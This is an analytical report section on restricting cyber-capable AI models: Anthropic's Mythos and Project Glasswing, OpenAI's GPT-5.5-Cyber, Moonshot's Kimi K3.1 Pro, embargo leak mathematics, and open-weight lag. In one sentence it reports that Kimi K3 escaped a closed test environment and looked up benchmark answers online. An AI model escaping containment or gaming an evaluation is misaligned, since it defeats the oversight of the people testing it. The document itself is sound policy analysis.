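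Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They treated growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by releasing less. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) describes later research with a related explanation, that companies may do more than the law requires to reduce support for stricter rules.

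Both sides are better off in the example because the people who might campaign are also the people the factory harms. With a model that finds software flaws, the victims could be patients at a hospital in a country where the developer has no office. Those patients have little influence on American regulation, so a company that only wanted to prevent a new law could ignore them.

The motive of forestalling regulation fits Anthropic's behaviour in April poorly. A company that wanted politicians to leave it alone would be unlikely to announce that its model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One month later, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing executive actions that could change the government's role in the launch of new models. Anthropic also asks for regulation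 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic may hope to shape such rules around things it already does, which would cost its competitors more than itself, but that would be a reason to invite regulation.

### Pressure from staff and customers

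AI companies depend on researchers who could easily find work at a competitor, so a company that ignores their objections risks losing them. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. There is much less evidence that staff influenced the Mythos decision. Anthropic's public explanation was about attackers and defenders, not its own workforce.

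Customers had clearer reasons to support the restriction. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and they also make software that an attacker with Mythos Preview might have broken into. Selling the model openly would have exposed some of Anthropic's most important business partners to attack before they could fix their products, while Project Glasswing gave them early use of the model. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar influence, writing in May that conversations with security officials and "major commercial entities" had informed its approach to access.

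Other customers want fewer restrictions. A penetration tester may switch to a competitor if the model keeps refusing their requests, and OpenAI set up Trusted Access partly to reduce such refusals. Customer pressure may therefore favour giving approved professionals access over withholding the product from everyone.

### Was the Mythos restriction marketing?

The least flattering explanation is that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because doing so was good for business. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Sceptics observed that Anthropic could have signed up its partners quietly and let the British government's AI Security Institute publish its tests as usual. Instead, Anthropic produced a glossy website that looked like a product launch.

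If the restriction was only a stunt, the model should be less capable than Anthropic claimed. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, which were already improving quickly, and reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Axios, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, succeeded in two of ten, but with so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck.

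In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50. He had reason to examine the question because critics had called his own explainer video alarmist.

The most thorough reply, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

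Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 major organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Mythos Preview also examined curl, a data transfer tool whose code experts and AI scanners had already checked many times. It reported five flaws, of which one was real but minor and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools.

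So Anthropic had good grounds for saying the model could write exploits unusually well, but weaker grounds for suggesting a leap in finding flaws. Exploit writing is also the strongest reason to restrict the model, because it turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI concluded that if everyone had the model, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

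Anthropic may still have considered the publicity, since a real danger can also be a useful advertisement. The tests rule out the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, but they cannot show whether it would have held the model back if doing so had brought no attention.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI faced the same accusation after it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in convincing prose, in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and messages that impersonated others, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others complained that they could not check its claims without the full model.

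OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the original fear was wrong, or that the nine-month delay gave people time to prepare. The full model was also weak by later standards, and today its release looks harmless.

Two features of the case bear on Mythos. First, OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2, so it gave up almost no revenue by waiting. The basic calculation predicts that restraint will be most common in such cases. Second, OpenAI did not control the outcome for long. In August 2019, while it was still withholding the full-size model, two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could then download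 a model of that kind.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single release can make a dangerous model available even if most developers would hold it back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when everyone involved wants only the common good.

Suppose that five developers have similar models and that releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that a given developer gets it right is 90 percent, so the chance that all five do is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 percent. In the remaining 41 percent of cases, at least one developer releases its model. In general, if *N* developers each have a probability *p* of making the mistake:

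*chance of at least one wrongful release = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

With ten developers the chance rises to 65 percent, even though none of them has become more reckless, because more people might make the mistake and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The same thing happens at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

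The 41 percent figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and if they always were, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 10 percent. Commercial pressure raises that chance. If the hope of profit made each developer 20 percent likely to misjudge the risk, the chance of a wrongful release would be 67 percent.

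Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party becomes less willing to act alone. The parties could share their evidence and decide together, although sharing may itself be dangerous if the evidence explains how to carry out an attack. They could also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to one another. Each developer would suppose that every other developer had considered the same release and decided against it, then ask how far to trust its own judgement. In one version of the mathematical model, the true value of a release and the developers' errors both typically vary by about one unit. A developer in a group of two should then release only if it estimates the benefit at above 0.54, and a developer in a group of four only if it estimates the benefit at above 1. A developer on its own could act on any estimate above zero.

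The argument can also count against caution. If a project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member can block it, and good projects will fail too often. An industry body that required all its members to approve each release would have this problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and disputes that acting without general consent is usually harmful. In cybersecurity, for instance, a developer that ignored its timid competitors might give defenders a tool they badly needed. The curse is therefore a reason for companies to take one another's judgement seriously, but they cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

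### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Developers can see what their competitors have released, which changes the calculation. Suppose a rival already sells a model with the same abilities, and a second release would raise the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. The expected extra harm is then $200 million instead of $2 billion. The second company can argue that its $500 million profit exceeds all of the extra harm, including harm to other people. But if every company expects another to release soon, each can use this argument to justify releasing first.

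Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to take precautions that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to take precautions and others did not.

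The version in force since July separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but Anthropic does promise to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic feared a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. It wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

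OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more direct. It said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer, saying only that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

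These clauses have a reasonable purpose. A company that kept a model off the market after everyone else had released an equivalent would lose money and protect nobody. But under these policies the company itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a financial interest in deciding that they are not. Critics also doubt how much the remaining promises mean. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the document was a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

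Anthropic's written policy has been a poor guide to its behaviour. Six weeks after dropping its unconditional promise, the company withheld Mythos Preview from general sale without waiting for any competitor to do the same.

### Did restraint spread?

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the way Anthropic was restricting Mythos. On 7 May, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber and offered it only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, which could suggest that it had come to share Anthropic's view.

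The order of events weakens this evidence. OpenAI's access programme was older than Project Glasswing, and the company had already restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. OpenAI said its releases had included safeguards specifically for cybersecurity since 2025. The two companies may have reached similar conclusions separately, because they were building similar models and faced similar risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted different things. In April Anthropic withheld its capable model, Mythos Preview, from the public. OpenAI sold its capable model, GPT-5.5, to everyone with safeguards, and restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refused less. OpenAI said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. So within weeks of Anthropic's decision, the public could buy a model that had done nearly as well as Mythos Preview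 in the 32-step attack, although its safeguards might stop them from using it that way. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed. This is some evidence that good safeguards can replace a ban on general sale, but a few weeks is too short a time to rule out a rare disaster.

The Chinese company Moonshot is a more surprising case, because it publishes its models' weights and cannot vet the people who download them. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and used an in-house test to compare how well the two could exploit real software flaws.

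| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Someone who had been using Kimi K3 to attack software would have found the new model much better.

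Removing training material is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because safeguards against misuse are easy to remove after release. Kimi K3 had few such safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model helped British and American government testers with exploits and offensive operations without resistance. Restoring the missing skills of K3.1 Pro is harder than removing a refusal, because a user has to supply suitable training material and pay for more training, though a well-funded attacker could still do it.

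Several of the motives described above could explain Moonshot's decision. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) placed it in the context of growing fears that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking. The company's reputation had also suffered after the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a closed test environment and looked up the answers to a benchmark online, which damaged its reputation further.

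Regulation is another possible reason. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), drawing on Reuters, noted that China had proposed export controls one week before the announcement. The controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The timing suggests a link, but Moonshot must have chosen its training material well before that week, so the proposal can explain the decision only if the company expected it.

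The cuts also seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Constantin reported Moonshot's results on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the released model scored 65.7 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. Most customers want a model that writes good code, and Moonshot could still sell them one. OpenAI likewise had little to lose commercially when it held back GPT-2.

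Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the upper limit of what freely available models can do in cybersecurity. Its scores fit this aim closely, since K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model by almost five percentage points without the cuts but finished almost five points behind with them. The standard depends entirely on what other companies publish, however, so if DeepSeek releases a more dangerous model next year, Moonshot can match it without breaking its own rule.

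## Why keep the group with access small, and has it worked?

A company keeps the group small mainly to give defenders a *head start*, a period when they have a capability that attackers cannot yet match. A small group is less likely to leak, can agree on a plan faster, and can still include the software makers that most other organisations depend on. In Project Glasswing, defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026, but by early November open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. By then, anyone could also download a model that performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the British government's simulated attacks.

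### What a small group does better

Anyone who learns of a flaw before a fix exists could exploit it, sell it or reveal it by mistake. Software makers therefore use an *embargo*, a period in which only the people preparing fixes know about the flaw. The best-known success began in early 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers.

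When a DNS server asks another server for an address, it attaches a random number between 0 and 65,535 and accepts the first reply with the same number. An attacker can send false replies that try to guess the number. Kaminsky found a way to try again immediately after each failure, so an attacker could soon succeed and send a bank's customers to a fake website. Nearly all DNS software had the same flaw, and if one maker had released a fix alone, it would have revealed the flaw in the others' software to attackers.

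Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March 2008 and agreed to randomise a second number, which made a correct guess up to about 65,000 times less likely. The fix revealed little about the attack, because extra randomness is a general precaution. The main software makers released their patches together on 8 July, more than three months after the meeting, and no details had leaked by then.

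Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public for another month, so that network operators could install the patches. This part of the plan failed after 13 days, when one researcher guessed the flaw correctly and a security company that already knew the details published them by mistake. Attack code appeared within days. Most operators could install a fix by then, though Apple did not release one until 31 July.

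Small groups can also act quickly, because members know whom to call and trust what they hear. This mattered more than secrecy against Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw Microsoft had already fixed. Each infected computer checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, so anyone who registered one could try to take control of millions of machines. Researchers started registering the addresses themselves. By February 2009, they had joined Microsoft, several security companies and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, in what became the Conficker Working Group.

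The worm's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day in more than 100 top-level domains, such as those of individual countries. Within weeks, the group persuaded registries around the world to block the addresses, relying more on personal contacts than on legal powers. In its 2011 report, *Lessons Learned*, the group said its greatest success was keeping the worm's authors from taking control of the infected machines, although they did reach some by another route. It said its greatest failure was that millions of computers remained infected. A few dozen experts could not make the owners clean them.

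A small group is also easier to monitor. Suppose each organisation holds 1,000 conversations with a model every day and automated checks flag 1 percent of them. With 50 organisations, the company's staff have 500 flagged conversations to read each day. With 5,000 organisations, they have 50,000 to read and will know much less about what each user normally does.

Finally, a small group can start with the software that many others use. Anthropic's first results included wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, which would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. One fix by wolfSSL's developers can protect all those devices, but only after their makers and owners install it.

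OpenAI draws a different conclusion from the same danger. Elly Rostoum, writing for the policy institute CEPA, summarised the company's argument that criminals will adopt whatever tools they can find, so the best defence is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. On this view, a hospital's software supplier loses part of its head start over attackers each month it remains outside the group.

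### What exclusion cost in the Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in computer processors that let a program read data it should not see, such as another program's passwords. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies worked on fixes with large cloud providers and operating system makers, and planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed in December that Linux developers were rushing through an unusually large change. The press published the story on 2 January, and the companies had to confirm it a day later.

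The secret had lasted seven months, and there is no public evidence that attackers used the flaws during that time. But many organisations that needed to prepare had no chance to. Smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news and had to pool what information they could find. OpenBSD's developers were not told either, and had a fix for Meltdown only in late February. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, before the story broke.

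Secrecy also made the insiders' work harder. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained in August 2018 that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux apart from one another, so they wrote separate fixes for the same problem. Debian, a widely used version of Linux run by volunteers, was left out. In January 2018, Intel had to withdraw some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly. A larger group might have caught such mistakes but would also have been more likely to leak. Restricting communication to protect a secret can therefore slow coordination, even though fast coordination was another reason for keeping the group small.

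Project Glasswing had a milder version of this problem. Anthropic wrote confidentiality into its partners' agreements at their request. But a partner that finds a flaw in another company's product has to be able to tell that company, even if the company is not a member. In May, Anthropic relaxed the rule so that partners could share findings with affected companies, governments, the press and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

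CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* noted that the first group of partners also had few members in power, water and healthcare, a gap Anthropic tried to fill in June. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicted that schools, hospitals and utilities without access might move to cloud services run by the few companies that had it. This would probably make their systems safer, but more of them would depend on the same few companies.

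### How the chance of a leak grows with the group

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also shows how much secrecy a company gives up by admitting more members. If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of leaking during the embargo, then:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

Suppose that each organisation has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in any month. Over a three-month embargo, *p* is about 1.5 percent.

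| Members | Chance of a leak in one month | Chance of a leak in three months | Expected number of leaks in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 17% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 22% | 53% | 0.75 |
| 200 | 63% | 95% | 3 |

Adding a 13th member raises the risk of a leak within three months by 1.2 percentage points, while adding a 201st raises it by less than 0.1 points because a leak is already almost certain. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep a group at 12 members but a poor reason to stop at 200. Shortening the embargo helps as much as shrinking the group. Fifty members who must keep a secret for one month are about as likely to leak it as 17 who must keep it for three.

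The argument for admitting the 201st member holds only if the first leak does all the damage, as it would if the secret were a single flaw that affects everyone. When the leak is access to a model, later leaks can add to the damage, because a second thief with a stolen account can attack targets that the first ignored. Each new member adds 0.015 to the expected number of leaks, so by this measure admitting the 201st is as risky as admitting the 13th.

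Project Glasswing risks both leaked findings and stolen access. Its members mostly search their own software, so a leak at one company might reveal that company's unfixed flaws but usually not everyone else's. But stolen access to Mythos Preview could threaten anyone.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, but members may share a contractor or cloud service, and a single break-in there could expose many of them at once. For the same *p*, this makes a leak less likely overall but worse when it happens. The members' risks also differ. A small organisation with no security staff may be much more likely to leak than a large bank, although the bank has more employees who could make a mistake.

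Almost immediately, in April, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, Just Security reported. Anthropic's suppliers are not on the list of partners, so more organisations could leak access than the list shows. The breach shows that a strict admissions policy can fail if it is easier to get in through a supplier. Anthropic might have used the same vendor if it had admitted only 12 partners, so the breach does not show that 50 were too many.

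### When someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo can also fail without a leak if an outsider discovers the flaw. Meltdown had existed in Intel processors for about two decades, yet at least three teams found it within months of one another. Horn worked at Google, and the others were at Graz University of Technology in Austria and the German company Cyberus Technology.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Firefox, Chrome and Android. They estimated that someone else independently finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that had been in private hands. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose only about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year, and that the average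 exploit remains usable for almost seven years.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Herr and colleagues used bug reports on popular products that many people were searching for flaws at the same time. Ablon and Bogart could count only public discoveries, so they would have missed any flaw that a rival government also found and kept secret. In both studies, most flaws went a year without a known second finder, so a 90-day embargo was a reasonable risk.

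Those figures date from when skilled people did the searching. Now many organisations can use similar AI models to search the same code. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security expert Himanshu Anand argues the 90-day convention rests on outdated assumptions, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it.

Keeping the group small helps less when outsiders rediscover flaws faster. With 12 members and the leak rate above, there is an 83 percent chance that no member leaks a flaw within three months. If outsiders have a 1.5 percent chance of finding the flaw in that time, roughly RAND's rate, the chance that it stays secret is 82 percent. If AI raises the outsiders' chance to 50 percent, the chance that it stays secret falls to 42 percent. Cutting the group from 12 members to one would then raise that only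 to 49 percent.

The best evidence from 2026 is suggestive but hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted two duplicates in the ledger in early September and more than 1,600 in early November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find and fix the flaw first. But some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice, and the jump may partly reflect bookkeeping because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

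AI also shortens the time between a fix and an attack. Attackers can see from a patch which part of a program has changed and work backwards to the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise, which gave users time to update. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn many recent patches for Firefox and Windows into working exploits on its own. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model could do something similar, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit, with Firefox fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. In 2008, the developers who fixed the DNS flaw could hide it behind a vague-looking patch for almost two weeks, but that plan would be much less reliable today.

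Anthropic has changed its own rules in the same direction. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the normal deadline for publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30 and sets a 45-day deadline for other flaws. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. A shorter deadline reduces the risk of leaks and rediscovery, but it gives volunteers much less time to write a fix.

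### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

The partners' public results are impressive. Anthropic reported that by 22 May Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and that Cloudflare's team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

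Most of the 10,000 serious flaws that partners reported remain secret, and so does the number they have fixed. Such secrecy is normal for an embargo, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but it means outsiders cannot check the total. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail a big problem and found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches.

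The results for open-source software are easier to check. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated serious. By 22 May, outside security firms and Anthropic's own staff had assessed 1,752 of them, judging 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them (14 percent).

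Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still within their 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Time alone did not solve the problem. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for flaws of every severity that its models had found in open-source software:

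| What had happened | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Critics used a lower figure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported Garrity's finding that only 217 flaws in the ledger were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since early September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

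KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures. The ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, but Anthropic's total of 629 includes every fix that a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. That is a large omission, because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total. KIberblick also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critical review with an advertisement for its own products.

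Seven months after the programme began, 629 of 5,087 reports had led to fixes, or 12 percent, which is still low. Dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates would be unfair, since maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about.

The difficulty arises partly because Anthropic moved some of the checking to the maintainers. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without independent review, sometimes because a project had asked for everything at once. In October it launched a scanner that lets open-source projects request a search and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 by early November. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor.

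Those results are compatible with the 94.2 percent of findings that outside firms have judged real, though they look far worse. Few real flaws are left in curl's heavily checked code, so false alarms make up a larger share of what a scanner reports. The outside firms also count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer does not think it is worth fixing. Curl has since decided that, for flaws of low and medium severity, the drawbacks of an embargo outweigh its benefits. It has stopped handling those reports in private and, according to KIberblick, now asks people to post them publicly.

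VulnCheck also argued that the flaws were not very dangerous. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic, attackers had used only two. Just Security estimated that attackers usually exploit 5 to 6 percent of flaws, which would be more than 20 of the 442. However, many of these flaws are new, and Anthropic would also expect a low number if defenders were fixing them in time, so we can't tell from this figure whether the flaws were harmless or the protection worked.

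These results show that the model was useful, but not that restricting it was necessary, since older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage might be that it judged severity better and raised fewer false alarms, which saves people time when they check the results. Anthropic reported that in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, business customers used the scanner with Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the open-source total in November, although the flaws may have been less serious. Anthropic attributed the speed mainly to these customers repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers.

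People who could check and repair software were therefore scarcer than access to the best model. In October, after Anthropic had opened Mythos models to many more users, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that experts still saw repairs as the bottleneck. Admitting another thousand organisations that search the same open-source libraries could even slow repairs by sending maintainers more duplicate reports, a drawback that would not apply to organisations that fix their own products.

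### How long the head start lasted

The most useful measure of defenders' head start is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because an attacker can run an open-weight model without filters or monitoring. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this gap preparation time for defenders. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

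AISI reached the lower figure with 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program. On these, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from the simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considered the longer test weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations.

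The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. When open-weight models catch up in capability, an attacker may be able to make many times more attempts for the same money.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a similar gap in October using Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity tests. Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag across all abilities at about four months in the first half of 2026.

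CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap and that restricting access no longer made sense.

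By late autumn the gap had closed, at least with the models of spring and early summer. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest. Moonshot published the weights in early November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training, so a less cautious developer might have closed the gap sooner.

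The seven-month head start was too short for open-source maintainers to deal with all the reports they received. They released 629 fixes in roughly that time, or about 90 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take another four years. Some of those reports are wrong or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller, but it would have to be more than 80 percent smaller for maintainers to clear it in another seven months.

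It is less clear how much harm the head start prevented. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. Lambert believed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had already reached Mythos's level, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new damage. Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a flaw in Firefox, for instance, a criminal must also get people to visit a malicious website.

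Lambert had become more nervous by the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws in popular software that people called "Black October". His argument also doesn't account for earlier repairs. If the internet coped well with GLM-5.3 in the autumn, that may be partly because companies such as Mozilla and Cloudflare had spent the previous months fixing their software. The same model might have done more damage in April. Nobody can test what an earlier open release would have done, so the calm after GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence against the restriction.

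### Why a head start helps less against biological risks

A head start is useful in cybersecurity because most of the work of fixing a flaw is finding it. An engineer can safely test an attack on an isolated copy of a program, change the code and send the repair to millions of devices at almost no cost, removing the flaw from every device that installs it. Just Security argued that this makes Anthropic's and OpenAI's approach uniquely effective for cyber risks, and warned that other dangers might need a different response.

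Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. If someone learned from a model how to make a dangerous virus more contagious, scientists would have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines in record time, but British and American regulators authorised the first ones about 11 months after the virus's genome became public, about four months after a seven-month head start would have ended.

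Scientists also could not safely publish details of a dangerous pathogen after an embargo, as security researchers do with software flaws. A description of a flaw is fairly harmless once users have installed the fix, but a recipe for a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades. Scientists could not prepare for every possibility by making each candidate virus in a laboratory either, because that would create the danger they wanted to prevent.

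The time available may be no longer in biology than in cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models in both fields and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that testers gave it.

The best reason to restrict a biology model is therefore to keep dangerous help scarce for as long as possible. Defenders can still use the extra time to set up protections that work against many pathogens at once, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Most of these take years to put in place.

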